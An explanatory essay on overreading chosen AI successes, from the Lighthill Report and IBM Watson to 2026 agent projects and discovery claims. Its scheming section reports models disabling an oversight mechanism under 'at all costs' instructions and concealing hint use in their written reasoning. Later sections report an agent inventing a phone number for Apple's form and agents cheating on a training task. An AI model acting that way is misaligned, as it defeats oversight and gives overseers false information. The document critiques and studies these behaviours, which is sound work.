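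Lighthill argued that methods which succeed in small domains fail in realistic ones because of a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each added element. For example, five different toy blocks can stand in towers on a table in 501 ways, if only the order within each tower matters. Ten blocks allow about 59 million arrangements, and twenty allow more than 300 billion billion. A program that examines every arrangement would therefore look impressive with five blocks but would never finish with twenty.

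The arithmetic is correct, but it rules out only exhaustive search. AI researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion and used heuristics, rules of thumb for skipping most of the possibilities. SHRDLU, for example, worked backwards from a goal instead of listing every arrangement. The board game Go has far more positions than any computer could examine, yet in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players because it had learned which moves were worth examining. Lighthill was right that success in a small domain does not show that a method will scale, but he did not prove that every method would fail to.

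John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", rejected Lighthill's verdict in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. But he complained that much AI work suffered from what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes the result without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. This objection is more useful than Lighthill's because how far a success extends depends on its mechanism. Anyone who knew that SHRDLU relied on a complete list of everything on the table could have predicted that it would struggle in a real kitchen, where nobody can write such a list.

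The *Lighthill Report* caused confidence in AI to collapse among British academics and funders for almost a decade. Winograd moved away from this approach to language and became one of its critics in the 1980s.

### From a quiz show to cancer treatment

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television. This was a much stricter test than the earlier two, because Watson faced human opponents and clues it had not seen before, and IBM could not pick the best outputs. Viewers saw Watson's mistakes, including the answer "Toronto" in a category about American cities.

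But IBM had picked the task. A *Jeopardy!* answer is usually a name or a short phrase, and IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers in a large sample were titles of Wikipedia articles. Watson produced many candidate answers, scored the evidence for each, and buzzed in only when its confidence was high enough, so it could often skip clues it was likely to get wrong.

IBM described Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems, a new era of computing" (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). It then promoted the system for medicine, especially for choosing cancer treatments. Choosing a treatment is very different from finding a phrase in a document. The right choice often depends on a patient's untidy records and on evidence that specialists disagree about, and months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

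The MD Anderson Cancer Center spent about $62 million on an advisory system that used IBM's Watson, and let the project lapse in 2016 without putting it into clinical use. University auditors criticised the contracts and spending but gave no opinion on whether the software worked. Another product, Watson for Oncology, reached hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the health-news outlet STAT reported, citing internal IBM documents, that specialists had found unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that IBM had trained the product on a small number of invented cases rather than real patients' records.

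Some results were better. Doctors at a hospital in Bangalore found that Watson for Oncology's recommendations agreed with their own experts' in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But this does not show that patients did better or that the experts needed the advice. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business.

A full record of every question Watson attempted on *Jeopardy!* would not have prevented this disappointment. Its scores were a fair measure of how well it played the quiz, and the mistake was to treat them as evidence about medicine.

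### The fallacy and its premises

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this mistake by the optimists the "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the term to AI as a whole. Bar-Hillel had been involved in machine translation from the start. MIT appointed him in 1951 to study its prospects, and he convened the 1952 conference that Dostert, in Hutchins's account, entered as a sceptic and left as a convert. Bar-Hillel later became a leading critic of the field.

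Dreyfus (2012) writes in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, "First step thinking has the idea of a successful last step built in." Someone who climbs a hill has gained height but has no assurance of reaching the sky. Mitchell quotes a similar comparison by Dreyfus's brother, the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened first-step claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

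Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. The system succeeds at a small or simplified version of the goal.
2. The small version differs from the goal only in degree.
3. More of the same method will make up the difference.
4. The goal is therefore within reach.

A demonstration supports only the first line, and the three cases went wrong in different places. The Georgetown method failed within months of serious work. The idea that translation is a matter of degree has held up much better, since machines gradually came to translate more text at higher quality. SHRDLU depended on complete knowledge of its world, so an ordinary room differed from its toy table in more than size. With Watson, even the first line is doubtful, because answering trivia is not a small version of treating cancer, although both involve questions and documents.

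Mitchell, writing after forecasts that self-driving cars would be common by 2020 had failed, restates the fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are Watson, the chess computer Deep Blue and GPT-3, each hailed as a step towards something much broader. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the usual obstacle is common sense, the background knowledge people use without noticing.

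A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion. Mitchell's own history of the field includes an example. In 1958 the New York Times reported on the perceptron, a simple machine inspired by nerve cells, which the US Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The forecast was absurd for that machine, and in 1969 Minsky and Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem. But the perceptron was an early form of the neural networks behind today's AI, which can talk and write. It turned out to be a first step, while the Georgetown dictionary codes did not, and nobody could have known this from the newspaper reports alone.

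GPT-3 is the weakest of Mitchell's three examples for a similar reason. Deep Blue's methods did not lead to machines that could do much besides play chess, but developers scaled up and extended GPT-3's method to build systems that can do a far wider range of tasks. People can still dispute whether those systems are on the way to general intelligence, but it was more reasonable to call GPT-3 a step in that direction in 2020 than it had been to call Deep Blue one in 1997.

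Critics have made the opposite mistake of treating a present limit as permanent. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for doubting that a computer could move a robot arm quickly enough to play ping-pong. In the 1980s an engineer at Bell Laboratories built a robot that could play.

### Wishful mnemonics

Names can make AI seem closer to its goal than it is. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs labels such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He called them "wishful mnemonics" because they described what the programmer hoped the code would do. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he suggested that researchers rename the code "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

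The 1954 demonstration fails McDermott's test. Plumb wrote that the system contained a "mechanical model of language" and rules of syntax. Described with neutral labels, the system was a procedure that checked the codes on neighbouring dictionary entries, then picked one of two English words and sometimes swapped the word order. It had no way to represent nouns, verbs or clauses.

IBM used similar language about Watson. An executive said that it could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds", and the company wrote on its website that Watson "understands context and nuance in seven languages". A hospital could expect a doctor who had read all those texts to notice when a treatment was dangerous for a particular patient, but nothing in the way Watson processed text justified expecting the same of it.

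Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks. By 2021 machines had outscored people on tests such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only limited versions of the skills they were named for, and on many of them a model could find the answer from statistical patterns in the questions. This is again a problem of construct validity, made worse by test names that mislead readers before they see a score.

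She accepts that such words can be harmless shorthand among specialists, but suspects that they influence specialists too. A neutral label can also mislead. Renaming a capable translation program "G0034" would not make it translate any worse, but a reader who looked only at its parts might underestimate it. McDermott's test can show when a claim relies on a system's name instead of evidence, but judging whether the name is accurate requires examining the system's performance.

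### Translation after ALPAC

The longest-running reply to the sceptics is that machine translation succeeded. Hutchins (2014) notes that even in the 1960s the operational systems satisfied many readers who needed information quickly, despite their disappointing quality. A nuclear scientist who wanted to know whether a Russian paper was relevant could put up with bad English. ALPAC judged machine translation mainly against human translation for American government agencies and paid little attention to other uses.

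The committee's conclusion was narrower than readers took it to be. It saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, but it admitted that nobody could rule out a sudden advance, and it wanted research on language and computers to continue. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the report might give mechanical translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Large-scale American funding stopped for about twenty years, and Hutchins recalls that an interest in the subject became almost shameful. Funders had expected too much because of the demonstration, and their disappointment made them underestimate the field.

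Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes how research revived in the 1980s and how later systems learned from large collections of existing translations. Georgetown's approach also continued in Systran, which relied on dictionaries and rules. Peter Toma developed a forerunner of Systran after leaving the Georgetown project in 1962. Systran's software began to provide free translation on the web in 1997, about four decades after Dostert's deadline. Over the next twenty years, statistical methods and then neural networks replaced most such systems.

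Dostert was therefore right that machines would one day translate between many languages, but wrong about when and how. His being right about the outcome may matter most to a historian, but an agency that funded the 1954 method because it expected working translations by 1959 still lost its money.

### The AI effect

Some defenders of AI think its critics never concede a success. They describe an "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described a chorus of critics who responded to each new success by saying it was not thinking. Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the well-known quip that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

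According to ALPAC, Victor Yngve, who led translation research at MIT, wrote in 1964 that machines would translate adequately only when they could "understand" the text. In 2021, Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages, along with chess and Go, among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines.

It can be reasonable to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Before anyone has automated a task, people can only guess which abilities it requires, and a working system may show that they guessed wrong. Many people expected that beating the world chess champion would require something like general intelligence, but Deep Blue showed that fast search and a good way of scoring positions were enough. A critic who changes the standard after each success, without saying in advance what would meet it, is harder to defend.

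The AI effect matters less for claims about general performance than for claims about intelligence. Someone who needs a Russian contract in English can check whether the translation is accurate without deciding whether the machine understood it. The effect also does not explain what happened to Watson in medicine, because nobody there dismissed a successful product by redefining success.

### Whether broad training changes the inference

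A stronger reply is that the historical cases no longer apply, because modern systems generalise as hand-built programs could not. Garvin had to write dictionary entries for each new kind of sentence, so success on one kind was little evidence of success on the next. A language model learns from a wide range of text, and the same training improves its performance on many tasks. GPT-3 could translate French into English fairly well, even though nobody had trained it specifically to translate and about 93% of the words in its training text were English. GPT-6 Astra, which settled several of Erdős's conjectures, is a general-purpose product, not a number theory program.

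This weakens the analogy. If abilities tend to improve together, success at one task is evidence about others, which it hardly was for SHRDLU. In 2021 Mitchell described the transfer of learning to new situations as an open problem and noted that neural networks often relied on shortcuts. Systems built since then transfer much more widely than those she described.

But transfer is a matter of degree. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question often changed whether models answered it correctly, so success doesn't always carry over even to the same question in other words. It also probably carries over better between two programming tasks than from programming to medical advice. Broad training gives a reason to expect that a demonstrated ability extends beyond the demonstration, but testing on other tasks is needed to measure how far. IBM could have tested Watson this way before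 selling it to hospitals.

### Talking apes and scheming machines

People with nothing to sell can also draw too much from chosen successes. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, see a similar problem in research on whether AI systems "scheme", that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals that conflict with what people want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

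The early reports of apes using sign language were exciting. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She may have been inventing a name for the swan, or signing separately for the water and the bird. The researchers could not tell which, because they recorded the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Ape researchers were also fond of their animals, and Francine Patterson, who raised the gorilla Koko, called herself Koko's mother.

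Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, initially believed that chimpanzees could learn language. He recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers, and analysed the whole record. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated demands for an orange. Nim had apparently learned that a stream of signs brought food sooner. After Terrace published his results, funding for the research collapsed.

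Summerfield and colleagues think many studies of scheming rely on anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, don't clearly define what would count as scheming, and describe models in unwarranted mental terms. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. The models sometimes took unethical actions, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. This could be scheming, but it could also be obedience to an emphatic instruction. Repeating the experiment without that instruction would help separate the two explanations.

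They say that the methods used so far are too weak to support strong claims "either way" about whether AI systems can scheme. They ask for more rigour because they take the risk seriously, and they give reasons to think that scheming is possible: developers often reward models for something slightly different from what they want, training data contains many examples of human scheming, and agents already set intermediate goals that nobody gave them.

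Researchers who study scheming can reply that they often need to show only that a behavior is possible. A model that disables its oversight even once, under any instructions, is able to do so, and it is better to learn this in a laboratory. That is a good reason to publish single cases, but a single case does not establish how likely a model is to act this way when nobody has pushed it to, which Summerfield and colleagues call its propensity.

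The charge of relying on anecdote also applies to some of this research more than the rest. Summerfield and colleagues themselves describe a study that compared models' responses to test questions with and without hints about the answers. The hints frequently changed the responses but were acknowledged in the models' written reasoning in only 20–30% of cases. The experiment had a comparison condition and a measured rate, but its interpretation is disputed. Some readers saw an attempt to deceive, while others doubt that written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer. AI researchers can also run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions, an advantage over Terrace, who spent long hours replaying videos of a single animal.

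## Showcase agent projects examined by outsiders

Outsiders can often check a claim about an AI agent because the developer releases the product or publishes the code that the agent wrote. This is easier than testing the claims about signing apes, which required Terrace to raise a chimpanzee. Some of these checks on AI agents have shown that the original claim was overstated, while others have confirmed more of it than sceptics expected.

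Outsiders had no such chance when Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023. In Google's video, Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands and chat aloud about what it saw. Google later acknowledged that it had given the model still images and written prompts and had shortened the responses. In one scene, Gemini appeared to recognise rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures. According to Google's developer blog, the prompt contained pictures of all three gestures and a hint that they were a game.

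In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin as the first AI software engineer, with videos of it completing programming jobs on its own. Once Devin was on sale, researchers at Answer.AI, a small AI laboratory, gave it 20 tasks, and in January 2025 they reported that it had succeeded at three. Cognition's videos alone would not have led viewers to expect such a low success rate, although 20 tasks leave a wide margin of error and the testers chose them.

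Coding agents have improved greatly since then. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The early Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 wrote one that compiled the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

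### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran 16 copies of Opus 4.6 in parallel for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C. He reported that it could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. It also passed 99% of the "torture tests" for GCC, the standard free C compiler, which has been in development since 1987.

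Claude wrote all the code, but Carlini did a good deal of engineering around it, mostly on tests and feedback that let the agents work without him. He collected test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents began to break old features while adding new ones, he set up automatic checks on every change.

Carlini's most important intervention probably came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. All 16 kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. He wrote a program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files. The agents got past this obstacle only because an experienced engineer saw the problem and had a finished compiler to compare against. The $20,000 does not include his time or the attempts with earlier models.

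Carlini disclosed the main weaknesses himself. The compiler relied on GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux on x86 processors, the type in most PCs. Its own version of that code was almost twice the permitted size. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration video used GCC's. The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. He tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the fixes often broke something else.

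Anthropic published the code, and within hours a user reported that the compiler failed to compile the example in its own instructions, a program that prints a greeting. The report attracted more than 200 comments, including jokes that programmers' jobs were safe. According to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the compiler had looked in the wrong place for two standard files. The failure depended on how a computer was set up, so it was a poor guide to the compiler's abilities. In *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), small programs that tested memory layout, macros and floating-point arithmetic produced the same output as when compiled with GCC.

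*CCC vs GCC* also describes an attempt to repeat the Linux result. Claude's compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,000 errors and produced no kernel, because the compiler had written faulty information for it. Anthropic's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, and a difference in set-up may explain why its build worked.

In the same series of tests, the compiler built a version of the database program SQLite that answered every query correctly but took over two hours to finish a benchmark. A version built with GCC, even without optimisation, took 10.3 seconds, making it 737 times faster. One of the benchmark's 42 operations ran 158,000 times slower than with GCC and accounted for nearly all of the two hours. The other 41 together were only about ten times slower.

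*CCC vs GCC* attributes the extreme case to small inefficiencies that compound over a billion repetitions. This cannot be right, because if each repetition takes ten times as long, a billion of them also take ten times as long. GCC's version would also have had to complete over 20 billion repetitions a second, more than one processor core could manage. The two versions were probably not doing the same work, perhaps because a bug made the slower one miss a shortcut.

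Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, tested a program that simulates a simple theoretical computer and got a very different result. Claude's compiler produced a version 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised one and 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised one. On this program, the compiler did better than its maker had claimed. Its output was therefore 2.76 times or more than 1,200 times slower than optimised GCC's, depending on which program the outsider chose to test.

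Random testing reduces the influence of such choices. Regehr (2026) used two generators from his research group that produce random C programs to expose compiler bugs. Someone had already found that Claude's compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr reduced each failing program he found to a few lines and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the bug behind it. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 programs from each generator and found no more mistranslations.

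This result helps assess a prediction by Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, on which many modern compilers are built. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) called the project a milestone and compared the code to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices looked to Lattner like ways of passing the tests, and he doubted that the compiler would work well beyond them. Regehr's experiment supports him in part. Random programs are unusually tricky, but a compiler that mistranslates 5–14% of them is less dependable than a 99% test score suggests. But if the agents had built the whole design around the tests, 11 fixes would hardly have been enough. Regehr had thought such a failure quite possible. His generators cover only part of the C language, and he is sure that other bugs remain.

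*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* reports that readers of the announcement soon split between those who saw a great feat by autonomous agents and those who saw a solved problem with endless examples online. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the compiler was impressive compared with what agents had done before but underwhelming compared with professional software. Regehr likewise thinks that many programmers could not write such a compiler in six months, but that it is not even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers.

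The agents had no internet access, but Lattner concluded that Claude had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC from its training data, and he saw nothing new in the design. The compiler is therefore weaker evidence of what the agents could do on projects with few precedents.

### A browser "from scratch"

A similar argument had begun in January 2026 over a web browser, after a much less careful announcement. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described how Cursor, which makes programming tools, had run hundreds of agents at once on a single project, where they wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive said the browser's rendering engine, which turns a page's code into a picture, was "from-scratch" and included a custom system for running JavaScript, the programming language of web pages.

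According to Kapoor and colleagues, people set up the project and then left the agents to work for about a week. The set-up took some experimenting. In an early version with no hierarchy, only two or three agents did useful work. Willison's (2026) *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note on Lin's article, describes the arrangement Cursor ended up with, in which planning agents created tasks, other agents carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether the project was finished.

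The cost is unclear. Kapoor and colleagues put it at $10,000–50,000 for about three billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, but Lin wrote of "trillions of tokens". At the same price per token, one trillion would have cost more than $3 million.

On 16 January, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) objected that Cursor had provided no working version of the code, build instructions or reproducible demonstration. Even a browser not expected to rival Chrome should compile and load a simple page. One user reported that the build failed with 32 errors.

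The browser partly worked, and Willison soon ran it himself. His notes, quoted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), describe a Google home page that looked mostly correct, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Cursor's Jordan Topoleski acknowledged "a lot of bugs at the end", according to R&D World.

The chief executive's description of the browser as "from scratch" was harder to defend. nindalf, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, found existing libraries for reading web pages, reading their style rules and running JavaScript in the browser's list of outside software, and dismissed the project as a repackaging of Servo, a browser engine written by people. The libraries contradict the chief executive's description, but they do not account for the whole browser. Kapoor and colleagues credited the agents with a functional engine that could also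 lay out and draw real sites, though they judged it far from production quality.

Another commenter, polyglotfacto, guessed from the experiment that AI cannot write a browser engine without supervision. One poor browser cannot establish that, but a rival project suggested that supervision helps. Willison (2026) recounts that a critic who writes as embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the publicity that they built a browser with one Codex agent in three days. Both browsers were written in Rust, but the critic's had 20,000 lines, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's, and could display web pages without any outside Rust libraries. The two may not have had the same features, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, the critic's browser is good evidence for the ability of coding agents and a reason to doubt that the task needed hundreds of them.

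Shortly before Cursor's announcement, Willison predicted that somebody would build a full web browser mostly with AI by 2029. After the announcement, he wrote that he might have been off by three years. Cursor's browser was far from complete, so it did not fulfil the prediction, but it made the prediction more likely to come true early.

Willison had also pointed out that browsers come with large collections of existing tests, a "cheat code" that would make the task easier. C compilers have them too. Lattner argues that coding agents do best when success is this easy to measure, so the two projects are better evidence about well-specified software than about open-ended use.

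### An app for the App Store

In the first run of their project CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They chose a task with easy coding but difficult bureaucracy, since publishing the app meant dealing with security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's reviewers.

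CRUX runs "open-world evaluations," in which an agent attempts a long, realistic task once or a few times. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs.

The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but Kapoor and colleagues consider only one intervention avoidable, which was needed because the agent had lost track of the login details they had given it. The other four were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own safeguards and a harness crash. They admit that blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call.

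The run cost about $1,000, of which only about $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set it to check every five minutes instead of the usual 30, which raised the cost considerably. Partway through, without being asked, the agent handed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Setup took about eight hours of human work and another $50, but a spammer would have to do it only once. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

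A pass/fail result would have hidden two problems. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details. The researchers had told it they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged the invention. The app also had visible defects. Its sound switch did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so approval is weak evidence of quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, the project didn't show whether the agent could handle a rejection.

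### Mythos Preview's cyber claims

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. Outsiders could not download it and try it themselves, as they had done with the compiler, but the UK AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated computer network. Mythos Preview carried out a complete attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later snapshot of the model did so in 6 of 10.

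This supports Anthropic's claim that the model can carry out long attacks on its own. But the simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show whether the model could break into a well-protected company. Ten attempts also leave the success rate very uncertain, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The improvement from three to six could be luck. If two equally capable checkpoints made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their counts would differ by at least three about 37% of the time.

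Anthropic's tests with the Firefox browser show how much a success rate can depend on the choice of tasks. Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into a complete attack in 72% of attempts, compared with about 1% for Opus 4.6. The test version lacked some of Firefox's usual defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview's success rate was 4.4%. That rate is a better guide to how the model would do with other flaws, but the 72% rate still matters to defenders because an attacker may need only one exploitable flaw.

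### The case for testing systems at their best

Kapoor and colleagues argue that tests like theirs provide early warning. Abilities that agents now show only with ample resources and help getting past incidental obstacles may soon be widespread, and institutions need time to prepare. Carlini similarly wanted to find out what models can "just barely achieve" in order to prepare for what they will later do reliably.

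Such a warning can come decades too early, as it did with the Georgetown translations of 1954. The compiler is a better reason to expect progress, because Carlini gave successive models the same project and later ones got further.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also repeated a test in which Claude ran a small office shop. The shop made substantial losses at first. A later version with newer models made a weekly profit, although journalists could still talk it into giving away stock. Cursor's browser, by contrast, was a single result with no earlier attempts to compare it with.

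The consequences of a false alarm also matter. Apple can prepare for a flood of machine-made apps fairly cheaply, so one successful submission is reason enough to start. A company that wants to replace its programmers with agents has much more to lose if the agents usually fail, so it should ask for a success rate first.

Kapoor and colleagues concede several objections. An agent's results may vary more between runs than they differ from another agent's, so a handful of runs is not enough to rank models. Other researchers cannot repeat a run exactly, and because the information online changes, a later agent may find the answer there. Experts must spend a lot of time judging the output, and the logs can be so long that they still miss important behaviour.

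It can also be hard to separate an agent's work from the help it received. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents had to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. On their own, both found ways to cheat, but one succeeded with human guidance. A report that left out the guidance would have greatly exaggerated what the agent could do alone.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten projects from 2025 and early 2026 and found that almost all lacked a clear statement of what the project measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of costs alongside results. For example, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare reported using Claude to recreate 94% of the features of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, for about $1,100. Outsiders pointed out that the project relied heavily on existing software and tests, and they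 found security limitations.

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations. Experimenters should state which ability they are testing and what would follow from a success. Anthropic and Cursor both left this ambiguous, so readers could judge the same software by different standards. Experimenters should record when, why and how people intervened. They should analyse the agent's logs and publish them so that others can check the conclusions. They should monitor the agent automatically while it works, because nobody noticed the invented phone number until afterwards.

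The fifth recommendation is to rehearse, which reveals faults in the set-up before they can spoil the main run. But rehearsals can become a form of selection if a developer keeps rehearsing until a run succeeds and then calls that run the real test. Kapoor and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting that they had held two rehearsals, both of which stopped before the submission to Apple. Finally, experimenters should report costs, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have achieved more.

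Kapoor and colleagues would also like to see success rates over many attempts or per dollar spent, where affordable. But they don't recommend disclosing how many other projects the experimenters tried and abandoned, so a company could follow all six of their recommendations and still publish only the projects that worked.

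## Claims of scientific and mathematical discovery

A valid proof establishes its theorem however many other attempts failed, unlike a compiler, which is useful only if it also works on new programs. But a company that publishes only its successful projects can still mislead people about how often its agents succeed.

Announcements of discoveries usually also claim that the result is new and that an AI system reached it with little human help. Nobody can confirm either claim by checking the result alone, because novelty depends on what other people already knew, and autonomy depends on who chose the question, what the model had seen in training and how closely people steered it. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic used Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Its prompts, which Willison quotes, included "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The "again" suggests that somebody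 had to push Claude more than once towards harder questions.

### Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the news. The ten solutions came from papers other people had already published. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". According to The Decoder, the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

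Bloom could refute the claim without finding an error in any proof. GPT-5's searches were still useful because relevant papers can be hard to find when fields use different terms. Tao regarded such searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

Anyone who judged later models only by the embarrassing episode of 2025 would have underestimated them. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove it and failed. Later, but still within a year of the 2025 episode, Astra settled conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark that really were open.

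### Anthropic's enzyme system

The dispute over Anthropic's first biological discovery is harder to judge because it concerns unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

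Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to search DNA databases for interesting new ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a string of repeated DNA next to the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein, a system Anthropic named ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic accepted that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein.

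Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. According to his account in the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised filed a patent application covering them in 2023. His group called them "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages (giant viruses) that carry them. The group had also recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. It had published none of this, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper with Claude. Seth Shipman, another researcher in the field, confirmed that he and others had known about the work for years.

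Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. This reply is compatible with Mestre's account of who was first. If he is right, biologists already knew about ART, and it was "novel" only in the sense that no one had published it. The solutions in the 2025 Erdős claims were not novel even in that sense, because they were already in print.

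Whether Claude found ART by itself is a separate question. Mestre suggested that his files might have ended up in Claude's training data, which would be a form of contamination, but he told elDiarioAR that he had no proof of this (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*). He thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the sequences and guided the agents towards them, though this is also only a suspicion. The agents may instead have found the same pattern in the same public databases. Mestre conceded that coincidences happen, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

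Anthropic's own evidence makes it plausible that Claude could spot the pattern without a hint. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the unusual repeats while it examined the DNA directly, and they connect this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But a transcript cannot show what was in the training data, and Anthropic's report described the instructions without giving the exact prompts. Outsiders would need the prompts to look for steering and access to the training data to rule out contamination.

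The biological importance of ART is also uncertain. The viruses produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats during infection, but nobody has established what the system does. Amodei told the UN Security Council that ART "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", and also called the finding preliminary. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre denies that ART resembles CRISPR at all. A working gene editor would be valuable no matter how many of the 200,000 genes yielded nothing, but Anthropic has not shown that it has one.

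### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean.

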